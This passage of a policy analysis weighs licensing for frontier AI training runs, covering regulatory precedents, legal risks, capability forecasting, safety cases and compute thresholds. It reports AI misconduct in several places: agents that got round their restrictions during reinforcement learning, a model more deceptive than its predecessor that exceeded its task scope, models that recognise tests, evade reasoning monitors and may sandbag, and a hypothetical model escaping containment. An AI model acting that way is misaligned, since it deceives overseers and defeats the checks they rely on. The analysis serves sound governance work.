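A training licence is more like an earlier stage of drug regulation, when a company must submit evidence from laboratory and animal studies to the FDA before testing a new drug on people. Larkfield would similarly be asking to run a risky experiment based on the results of safer ones. But Larkfield's evidence would come from different models from the one it wants to train, whereas animal studies use the same molecule that people will later take.

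Nuclear power is a closer parallel in timing. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that a reactor needs both a construction permit and an operating licence. Traditionally, an American utility applied for these separately, so it could spend years building a plant and then fail to get permission to run it. In 1989, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission introduced a combined licence to reduce that risk. A combined licence for AI would reassure investors, but the regulator would have to settle the conditions for release before anyone had seen the model. Salvador proposes a compromise in which those conditions are written during training.

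An AI model can be dangerous before it is finished, whereas a half-built reactor can't melt down because it has no fuel in it. A half-trained model may already be worth stealing, and the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack did its damage during testing. A training licence would therefore need much stricter safety conditions than a reactor construction permit.

Critics of licensing cite nuclear power as an industry that regulators slowed almost to a halt. Salvador accepts that the approval process held nuclear power back, but notes that the general stagnation of electricity generation may explain part of the decline. He considers delay one of the most serious problems with his scheme. Drug approval offers some hope, because the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. That is still more than twice as long as Larkfield's run.

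### What makes a licensing system strict or lenient

Two countries could both require training licences and get very different results, depending mostly on who has the burden of proof. Both Salvador and ControlAI would make the developer show that its plans are safe. A more lenient law would let the developer go ahead unless officials could show that the run was dangerous. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so whichever side has the burden of proof will often lose.

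A law must also say whether a developer can proceed or has to wait if the regulator doesn't answer in time. American drug law has used both rules. Salvador recounts that under a 1938 act, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA didn't reject it within 60 days. After the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962 and made companies wait for approval. Human trials still follow the older rule, and can begin 30 days after an application unless the FDA objects.

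If an application counts as approved when the regulator doesn't answer in time, an understaffed regulator can't hold up a developer indefinitely, but it may refuse applications because it hasn't had time to read them. If the application counts as refused instead, a government can block a company by doing nothing. A compromise would be to treat the lack of an answer as a refusal that the developer could immediately challenge in court.

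Salvador would have developers run most of the tests, with inspectors watching some and repeating others. He suggests keeping secret which tests will be repeated, and letting the regulator build a private collection of its own tests. He cites as a warning Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million cars with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. An employee exposed the deception in 2015 when he defied his supervisors and told regulators.

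Private evaluators could do some of this work, as in Amodei's plan. Salvador doubts that a handful of developers could support a competitive market in private regulation, and worries about handing extremely valuable models to small firms. Evaluators would also have a conflict of interest if the developers whose models they test chose and paid them.

ControlAI would fund the regulator through fees from the companies it regulates. The FDA is already partly funded this way. In 2024, fees paid for $2.4 billion of the $4.6 billion it spent on the safety of medical products. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to charge, so losing a single large applicant could leave it short of money. Taxpayer funding would avoid that problem but expose the regulator to budget cuts.

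A regulator may find it harder to get staff than money. More than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts work in the FAA's aircraft certification service. According to figures from 2020, only about 5% of people with AI doctorates worked in government. Salvador thinks a regulator could manage with a small team, because it would handle only a few applications at once and could hire academics as consultants. It would also learn things no single company knows, since it would see confidential results from all of them.

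Smith suggests placing the regulator in the Commerce Department, which already handles export controls, or in the Energy Department, which has national laboratories and supercomputers. He would also consider a new agency. He thinks speed might be the regulator's most important quality, wherever it is placed.

### Would licensing entrench the largest companies?

Most of the people qualified to regulate frontier AI work for the companies that would need licences, or could later be hired by them. This raises serious concern about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees. A licensing system can favour large companies even without capture. Salvador cites research showing that firms with many products tend to get approvals faster and with less evidence.

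As remedies, Salvador proposes that former officials should have to wait before joining a frontier developer, and that fees from large companies could subsidise small ones. He considers the problem fairly easy to solve, because a high threshold would exempt most small companies. But the company most likely to suffer is a new one that wants to compete at the frontier, and no exemption would help it. Salvador also suggests that the regulator could save effort by using automated tests from developers it trusts, though new companies would then have to pass tests written by their competitors.

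Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to licensing more fundamentally. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe licences to build powerful AI as a form of nonproliferation, an attempt to limit who has a capability. They doubt that governments could enforce such limits for long, since knowledge of how to build AI is widespread and any given capability keeps getting cheaper. They expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can adapt.

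Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation would make society more fragile. If everyone relied on a few approved models, one flaw could affect a huge number of users, and people who had counted on keeping dangerous models scarce would be badly prepared when one leaked. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening defences against threats like cyberattacks and engineered diseases so that misuse does less damage.

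Supporters of licensing can reply that the cost of training already limits frontier development to a few companies, and that a government can license training and build defences at the same time. The two sides mainly disagree about whether society would have time to adapt, and the Hugging Face attack gives some support to both. Hugging Face caught the break-in before OpenAI did, so good defences at the target mattered more than OpenAI's controls. But the damage was limited, and a more capable model might leave its victims much less time to respond.

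Another option is to regulate companies rather than individual training runs. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes rules that would apply to a developer once, for example, its annual spending on AI research or compute passed a certain level. Officials would look mainly at the company's procedures and activities, though some rules would still apply to particular models.

A licensing law could borrow this idea by licensing a well-run company to carry out many training runs over a year or two. Larkfield would not have to reapply whenever its plans changed, and companies would find it harder to avoid the rules by splitting a large run into smaller ones. But the regulator could not examine an unusually risky run in advance unless the company had to report it separately.

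### Could officials abuse the power?

A licensing authority can reward its friends and punish its enemies, and events in 2026 have made this worry less theoretical. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the Center for American Progress argues that the White House already decides when companies may release their models, without clear authority from Congress. The liberal think tank is a persistent critic of the administration, but it cites a series of documented steps.

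Reddy (2026) explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the June executive order required security agencies to create a classified test of hacking ability and let developers ask whether an unreleased model was capable enough to fall under a voluntary framework. The export restrictions on Anthropic's models came ten days after the order, and the administration lifted them within weeks, according to Law4Startups' *US lifts Anthropic license requirements*.

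OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. By 8 July, the company had official clearance for a general release. In early August, the administration reportedly completed the framework but did not publish it.

The Center for American Progress warns that an unscrupulous government could exploit such a system by giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or by holding back a product that competed with a company in which the president's family had invested. The think tank doesn't claim that either has happened. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants any restriction to be public and open to challenge in court, and suggests that Congress should perhaps be able to overrule it.

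All of this concerns release, but the temptation would be at least as great with training. Outsiders can compare a blocked model with others already on the market and judge whether the government is being fair. If a regulator refuses to let Larkfield start a training run, outsiders have only the application to go on, and most of that is confidential.

Supporters of licensing can draw the opposite lesson from these events. They can argue that a government that fears a model will find some way to stop it, so the law should at least require written reasons and fixed deadlines. ControlAI would also spread power among several commissioners with staggered terms, and let neither party hold more than half the seats plus one. This would be a much weaker safeguard if the president could dismiss commissioners at will. *A Narrow Path* also calls for regulators to be adequately independent of politicians,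 which would be difficult in a country like China.

### Would an American law survive in court?

Mark and Scher think a carefully written licensing law could survive a constitutional challenge. Both support strict controls on dangerous AI, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence. Still, they describe in detail how a licensing law could fail.

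One risk is that a regulator acts without clear authority. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to settle questions of great economic or political importance. Licensing frontier AI would surely be such a question. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) similarly finds that a comprehensive licensing system would probably need substantial new legislation, and warns against creating one by executive order in almost all cases.

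Even with that authority, the agency would be slow to make its rules. Mark and Scher describe up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment and up to 90 more days of review. These steps could take up to eight months, not counting the time needed to write the rules and answer the comments. Congress could shorten the process. Courts can also strike down rules they find arbitrary, so the agency would need good evidence for every threshold and test.

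Licensing also raises a free speech problem. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. The courts that heard the case treated his source code as protected speech, though the ruling doesn't bind other courts. Mark and Scher expect judges to protect training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss, but not model weights, which only instruct a machine. They also expect some protection for what people write with a model's help.

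If a court decided that training licences restricted speech, it would treat them as a "prior restraint", a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. Such rules can be lawful if they have clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts. The government must also bear the burden of justifying a refusal, which is hard to reconcile with proposals that make the developer prove its model safe.

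The government's best answer would be that it is controlling dangerous conduct, regardless of the content of a model's output. Courts are more lenient with such rules. The argument would be weaker for a test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon, because the result depends on that content. The government might then have to show that its rule was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest, such as national security. A training licence seems easier to defend than release approval, since it restricts a computation rather than a publication.

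A developer that already had a licence would have further protection. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he was likely to be liable. Mark and Scher conclude that an AI company might also be entitled to a hearing before it lost its licence. In an emergency, the government could probably act first and hold the hearing later, as it can when it seizes diseased food.

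First-time applicants would have a weaker claim, because courts are unlikely to recognise a right to a model that doesn't exist. Money already spent on preparing the run could complicate this, so Mark and Scher want the law to state exactly when a developer's rights begin. They also recommend licences that expire unless the company renews them, so that nobody acquires a permanent right to train. They leave open whether a company in Larkfield's position could demand compensation for a model it had paid to train but wasn't allowed to release.

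## Can a developer show that a model is safe before it exists?

A developer cannot show this as an aircraft maker can for a finished aircraft, because there is no model to test yet. A company like Larkfield has to rely on indirect evidence. It can forecast the model's performance from scaling laws, test earlier or smaller models, and explain how it will secure and monitor the training run and under what conditions it would stop. This evidence can show roughly how capable the model will be overall and how well the developer is prepared to contain it. It is much less reliable for predicting whether the model will have a particular dangerous ability, which is what a regulator most needs to know.

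### Why loss is easier to predict than hacking

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the standard formula, which in simplified notation is:

Loss = E + A/p^a + B/d^b

Here p is the number of weights in the model and d is the amount of training data. The developer estimates the other five numbers from small runs. E is the loss that would remain however large the model became. If a were 0.3, for example, multiplying the number of weights by ten would halve the second term.

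Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 4 million to 34 million weights and tested it on models about eight times larger than the largest of these. It predicted their loss accurately, but only when the researchers had tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size. With 16 combinations, they couldn't fit it reliably. They also found that small errors grow quickly in forecasts for much larger models, because those forecasts depend more on E, which is hard to estimate from small models. Larkfield already has large models, and its next run may be only a few times bigger than its last, so it should be able to forecast the loss fairly well.

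The loss is a poor measure of hacking ability because it is an average over all kinds of text. A model could get much better at breaking into computers while the average hardly changed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies this averaging as one reason why forecasts of specific abilities go wrong. Forecasts also go wrong because researchers usually measure an ability by the share of tasks a model completes, and the calculations behind that score make its relationship with compute less clear, as *LLMs on the Line* (2025) explains.

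Suppose a break-in takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed in about 1% of attempts. If it improves to 95% per step, it will succeed in 36%. The underlying skill has improved steadily, but someone who counts only successful break-ins would see a sudden jump. Some changes inside models also seem truly abrupt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, notes that such transitions prevent this kind of forecasting for individual abilities, even though the overall loss is predictable.

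The developer's choices also make a model's abilities harder to predict. Models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities if they learned from the same data, but Lourie and colleagues warn that this relationship no longer holds when the data changes. Training after pretraining can also greatly improve performance, so models pretrained with similar amounts of compute vary widely, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). Frontier developers constantly change both their data and their later training.

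*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing results and found that performance on particular tasks closely followed a simple scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend.

### How accurate are the best forecasts?

Some forecasts need no data from the run itself. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods using the records of 38 models. The researchers then used one that predicts a model's general strength from its release date, and its test scores from that strength. They predicted that at the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults, but that agents with a simple set-up would solve only 54%. To decide which forecast to use,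 a regulator would have to guess how much effort people would put into getting the most out of the model.

The most precise methods need data from a training run that has already begun. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes a system that predicts the rest of a run from its early loss and test scores. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99%, which is 44% lower than the usual method's. It correctly predicted which of two training set-ups would finish ahead 76.6% of the time. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) forecast accuracy across an 18-fold increase in compute during training, with about half the error of existing methods.

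The largest of these studies, *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, November 2026), collected 682 real training runs and showed forecasters the first 20% of each, along with its settings and code. The forecasters included 11 language models and several statistical methods. The best language model cut the error in predicting loss by 66%, compared with assuming that the last observed value would not change. For the rewards that models earn during reinforcement learning, the best reduction was 43%. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

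A failed run in this study is one where training goes wrong, so the result doesn't directly measure how well anyone can predict danger. The result is still discouraging for a regulator, because failure is much easier to define than danger and researchers have many more examples of it. The weaker results for reinforcement learning are a particular concern, because OpenAI's agents learned to get round their restrictions during that phase, before the Hugging Face attack.

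Signals from inside a model may eventually help. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports on five sets of small public models that learn, partway through training, to copy repeated sequences. A known internal precursor appeared before this ability did, and in four of the five sets it gave earlier warning than the best signal from the loss. But the researchers already knew which ability to look for and which precursor comes before it, and the prediction they had registered about the timing was wrong.

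### What earlier models can't tell a regulator

Larkfield could also test its existing models and argue that the next one will be similar. That argument is risky, as OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows. OpenAI had rated the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol as High, one level below Critical, under its internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In August, it concluded from tests of a newer model that it could no longer rule out a Critical rating. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, which means that with suitable tools the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

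A new model can also behave worse than its predecessor. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was more deceptive than the previous model (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also tended to exceed the scope of its tasks without checking. The previous model had done better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's alignment tests, so a regulator extrapolating from those two models would have expected further improvement. OpenAI found the problem because it had a finished model to test, which is an argument for release approval.

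Even tests of an existing model can miss rare behaviour, because a developer tries thousands of requests and the public later makes billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that the riskiest responses in a small sample follow a pattern that lets researchers forecast failures across up to 1,000 times as many requests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes forecasts of this kind for eleven models, based on 44 prompts each, but every model's forecast was too low for at least some larger numbers of prompts. In one case, the worst probability of a forbidden response was 246 times the forecast.

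The most direct way to measure some dangers is to study how much a model helps people do something harmful, but *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that such studies can take months. It proposes using earlier human studies to work out how a model's scores on cheaper tests relate to the help it gives, estimating a new model's help from its scores, and repeating the human study only when the estimate is worrying. Larkfield could apply the same method to scores it predicts for a model it has not yet trained, but errors in the predicted scores would add to errors in the estimate of help.

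Regulators have no agreed tests for some of the most serious dangers. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and no settled method for measuring hacking or weapons abilities. She was analysing OpenAI's proposal for testing models before release. A rule that applied before training would require the same measurements and a way to predict their results.

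### Models that know they are being tested

Every forecast based on past test scores assumes that the scores reflect how models behave outside tests. That assumption is harder to defend now that some models can recognise when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported in 2025 that this Anthropic model showed evaluation awareness about 13% of the time in one set of tests, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this awareness, misbehaviour rose in some cases, though the model remained at least as well aligned as earlier ones.

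The problem has since grown. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that outside testers also disagreed about the model's biological abilities. One group found large improvements, another found both gains and losses, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. Mowshowitz suspects the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. The testers may instead have measured different things, but a regulator couldn't easily tell which explanation was right.

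There is good evidence that models can deliberately underperform, but less evidence that they do so unprompted. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform without being detected. If Larkfield's last model did this, the company's forecast for its next one would start from scores that were too low, even if it had done the calculations honestly. OpenAI cautions that a model isn't shown to be reliable just because no failures have been observed. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that understanding exactly what models can do gets harder as they improve (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

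### Building a safety case

A safety case combines all this evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose and setting. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. Engineers often draw it as a tree so that a reviewer can see which claims would be affected if one piece of evidence proved wrong.

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) defines an AI safety case as applying to a system deployed in a particular setting, and notes that no frontier company had published one as of January 2025. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that a safety case should cover a system's whole life, as safety engineers expect in other industries. A safety case for a training licence would have to begin before the system exists.

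Larkfield might claim that its model will not break into anyone else's computers during training or internal testing. It would argue that a successful attack requires the ability to carry it out, a way out of the test environment, and enough time before someone intervenes. It would then try to show that the model will lack these things.

| Smaller claim | Evidence Larkfield could offer | Main weakness |
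|---|---|---|
| For the first half of the run, the model won't be able to break into well-defended systems | Forecasts, and hacking tests on Larkfield's last model | Forecasts of a single ability often miss |
| The model can't get out of its test environment | Outside specialists and Larkfield's best existing model spent weeks trying to escape | A better hacker may find a flaw that they missed |
| If it does get out, staff will stop it within minutes | Drills in which monitors had to catch staged attacks | The model may learn to hide from monitors |

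The evidence for the first claim is harder to obtain than it looks. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but worried that the model had seen the material before. It built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and the model found and used two other flaws that nobody had known about. A regulator that relied on an old public test could overestimate a model's skill if the model had already seen the answers. A new test may also reveal abilities that the developer hadn't planned to test.

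The other two claims are about process, and an inspector can check much of the evidence before the run starts. OpenAI now encrypts saved copies of Astra-class models, monitors all their tool use, alerts people who can stop it, and requires a model to pass alignment tests before staff can use it widely. It paused work that didn't meet these conditions. In September, the company said it would temporarily halt training of its top models on tasks involving external tools, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. A licence could turn a decision like that into a stop rule by specifying the trigger in advance.

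The failures in the tree are probably not independent, because a model clever enough to escape is also more likely to fool the monitors. Suppose there were a 10% chance that the model would escape and a 10% chance that the monitors would miss it. The chance of both would be 1% if the failures were independent, but 5% if the monitors missed half of all escapes. Both safeguards failed in the Hugging Face attack.

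Other regulators can demand much greater precision. *Certified Safe* cites an American rule for space launches that caps the expected number of casualties from certain hazards at 0.0001. Nobody can make such calculations reliably for most AI risks, so Salvador discusses an alternative standard, in which a developer must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable and keep it below a clearly unacceptable level. Larkfield could meet the first part with good engineering, but for the second it would still need some estimate of how dangerous the model might be.

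### What happens when reviewers make mistakes

Suppose developers propose 1,000 training runs, 100 of which would produce a model that causes serious harm. Reviewers catch 80% of the dangerous runs but wrongly refuse 20% of the safe ones. These numbers are invented, and given the forecasting record, real reviewers may be less accurate.

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs | 20 | 80 | 100 |
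| Safe runs | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

About 2.7% of the approved runs are still dangerous (20 of 740), and about 69% of the refusals are mistaken (180 of 260). Most refusals are mistaken even though the reviewers are usually right, because safe runs far outnumber dangerous ones. If only 1% of proposed runs were dangerous, 96% of refusals would be mistaken. If half were dangerous, only 20% of refusals would be mistaken, but 20% of approved runs would be dangerous.

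With reviewers like these, which runs the regulator can refuse depends almost entirely on the burden of proof. If the developer must show with 99% confidence that its run is safe, the regulator would have to refuse all 1,000, because even a run that passes review is only 97.3% likely to be safe. If officials must instead show that a run is more likely than not to be dangerous, they couldn't refuse any, because even a run that fails review has only a 31% chance of being dangerous.

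A legislature could instead compare the costs of the two mistakes. Let H be the harm from one dangerous run and V the value lost when a regulator blocks a safe one. The 1,000 runs cost society 100H without licensing, 20H + 180V with review, and 900V with a complete ban. Review is better than no licensing if H is more than 2.25 times V, and a ban is better than review if H is more than 36 times V. If a safe model is worth $10 billion, review is worthwhile once a dangerous one would do more than $22.5 billion of damage, and a ban is better still above $360 billion.

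This helps explain why people who agree about the evidence can still disagree about licensing. Someone who thinks a bad run could kill millions of people will conclude that review isn't good enough, while someone who expects limited and repairable damage may not want licensing at all. Better tests would make review the best option across a wider range of harm estimates. If reviewers caught 99% of dangerous runs and wrongly refused only 10% of safe ones, a ban would be better than review only if H were more than 810 times V.

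### Is a strict licence really a ban?

If nobody can prove that an untrained frontier model will be safe, a law that requires such proof will stop frontier training. Some supporters of licensing would welcome this. ControlAI, whose scheme forbids any system without a robust safety case, would presumably regard repeated refusals as the intended result. Others would rather ban frontier training openly, as in proposals for an international halt on large training runs.

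Even a strict licence would probably allow some training. A developer that wanted to build a model well behind the frontier could point to similar models that people had already used for a year or more. The law would then let the frontier advance only as fast as the evidence of safety. This limit would be imperfect, because even a small step can bring a surprise, as when GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than its immediate predecessor. But it would be much less drastic than ending the development of large models.

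A demanding standard may also improve the evidence by giving developers a reason to test more, an effect Carpenter and Ezell see in drug regulation. Companies that spend billions of dollars on computing could pay for a lot of research on forecasting if a licence depended on it. They would lose that incentive if they came to believe that no evidence would be enough. A legislature that wants a ban would do better to pass one than to have applicants spend months preparing cases that could never succeed.

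### Giving permission in stages

The other response to uncertainty is to permit only part of a run, then decide about the rest after testing what the developer has built so far. Drug trials work this way. Carpenter and Ezell describe how companies first check a drug for basic toxicity in people without the disease, and only later test its safety and effectiveness in patients. Larkfield might similarly get permission for the first tenth of its run, then for the second, and the regulator could refuse at each checkpoint.

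This fits the forecasting evidence, since the most accurate methods need the early part of a run and a shorter forecast leaves less room for error. It would also let the first review be less strict. Suppose reviewers catch only 50 of the 100 dangerous runs before training and wrongly refuse 90 safe ones. At a checkpoint, with a real model to test, they catch 80% of the remaining dangerous runs and wrongly stop 10% of the remaining safe ones. Then 10 dangerous runs reach completion and 171 safe ones are wrongly stopped. Both figures are lower than under the single review, which let through 20 dangerous runs and refused 180 safe ones.

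The improvement depends on accurate test results. If models recognised the checkpoint tests and the share of dangerous runs caught there fell from 80% to 40%, 30 dangerous runs would finish, which is worse than under the single review. Developers would also need strong security from the first day of training, because a partly trained model would exist before the regulator had decided.

Timing the checkpoints is difficult too. An ability could appear between two of them, and tests during pretraining may miss abilities that emerge only in reinforcement learning, so a regulator would want especially frequent checks in that phase. If Larkfield stopped for two days after each tenth of its run, the nine pauses would cost $86 million in idle chips, about 12% of the cost of the run. It could avoid most of this cost by continuing to train while the tests ran, but it would then learn about a dangerous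 ability a little later.

Governments could also introduce the law itself in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that developers should first have to notify the government of planned frontier runs, then submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually need approval. If the assessments included forecasts, officials could spend several years comparing those forecasts with the finished models before they had the power to refuse approval. They would then have real error rates to replace the invented ones above.

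## Which training runs should need a licence?

Most proposals use a compute threshold to decide which training runs need a licence. A developer can work out how much compute a run will use from its plans, so it can tell before it starts whether it needs a licence. But as training methods improve, developers can build equally dangerous models with less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually goes out of date.

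### Why compute is the usual trigger

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out the case for using a compute threshold. Developers already estimate compute before a large run, because they have to budget for the chips. A regulator can check the figure with the company that rents out the chips, without seeing the model's design or data. Developers can't easily avoid the rule by using less compute, because the same methods would then produce a weaker model. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and most small companies.

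The usual estimate for pretraining is:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and parts of words) in the training data. Active parameters are the weights the model uses to process each token, which in many large models are only some of the total. The factor of 6 comes from the operations needed per active weight for each token, about two to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the weights.

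Suppose a developer plans a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data:

C = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This run is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but below California's threshold of 10^26. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, it would take 10,000 H100 chips about 70 days and cost $34 million.

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) let developers estimate compute from either the model's design or the hardware. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), developers may use any method that is accurate to within 30%. That is precise enough for most runs. With a threshold of 10^25, only estimates between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 would leave doubt about whether a run exceeded it.

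Compute is much less reliable as a measure of danger. It correlates with loss, loss with ability, and ability with harm, but none of these relationships is exact. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use compute only as an initial filter to identify models worth examining, and then use tests to determine most of the safeguards. They also argue that stricter requirements should generally have higher thresholds. A training licence is a very strict requirement, so their reasoning supports a high threshold, or at least a quick way to clear runs that pose little risk. Similarly, the EU lets a developer above its threshold try to show that its model doesn't pose systemic risk.

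### Where proposals set the threshold

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them specify thresholds: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues; a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence; ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*; and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. All four would forbid the largest training runs, and three would also license or monitor smaller ones.

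| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Forbidden above | Limits on a cluster's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10^25 FLOP | None given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of an existing model | Monitoring above 16 H100 chips |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second; forbidden above 10^19 |
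| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP per second; forbidden above 10^20 |

At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $14,000 and one of 10^27 about $1.4 billion. The example run and a run the size of Grok 4's would both be illegal under the two strictest proposals, but would need only a licence under the other two.

The speed limits determine how quickly anyone could break the rules on total compute. A cluster running at Aguirre's maximum speed would reach 10^27 FLOP in under four months, while one running at the maximum in *A Narrow Path* would take more than three years. Sixteen H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would take about five years to reach the 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues would forbid.

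Some earlier drafts were stricter. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found proposed thresholds for regulation as low as 10^21 FLOP. One draft would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10^23 FLOP, and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Andrea Miotti, who proposed the 10^21 figure with Akash Wasil, later helped write *A Narrow Path*, whose licensing threshold is 10,000 times higher.

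The spread is so wide partly because nobody has found a level of compute at which models become dangerous. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) found no research suggesting that models above that threshold were particularly likely to cause a catastrophe. The number was a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

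### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. This trend is known as algorithmic progress, though better data also contributes. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third of its previous level each year, a developer could match the example model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and about 2.7 × 10^24 after two. After about ten months, an equally capable model would no longer need a licence under a 10^25 FLOP threshold.

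The threefold rate comes from a study of pretraining between 2012 and 2023. Most newer estimates of training efficiency are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on a single scale of ability and used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much ability increases with compute. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls sixfold each year, but results differed so much between the Llama generations that the range runs from no improvement to 50-fold.

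The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach each level of ability. For models from 2023 to 2025, that minimum fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, depending on the averaging method. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a subjective estimate of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

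Two other estimates are lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates into a rate of about 2.5-fold. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) finds about 1.6-fold when the data and model size stay the same.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Example model after one year | After two years | Below 10^25 FLOP after |
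|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 1.5 × 10^25 | 9.4 × 10^24 | 22 months |
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 9.6 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 11 months |
| Illustration above | 3-fold | 8.0 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 10 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.0 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^23 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 5 months |
| MIRI, highest figure | 60-fold | 4.0 × 10^23 | 6.7 × 10^21 | 3 months |

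These estimates measure different things. Tadepalli mainly studies the cost of running models, which is less relevant to a training threshold. Gundlach leaves out better data, which developers will certainly use. MIRI's measure is closest to what a regulator needs, because it shows how little compute a newcomer would need to match an older model, but it is based on few models. Ho warns that this method can produce absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold fall in required compute in one year. A fall of several-fold a year seems the most reasonable assumption, and at that rate a threshold of 10^25 would stop covering the example model within a year.

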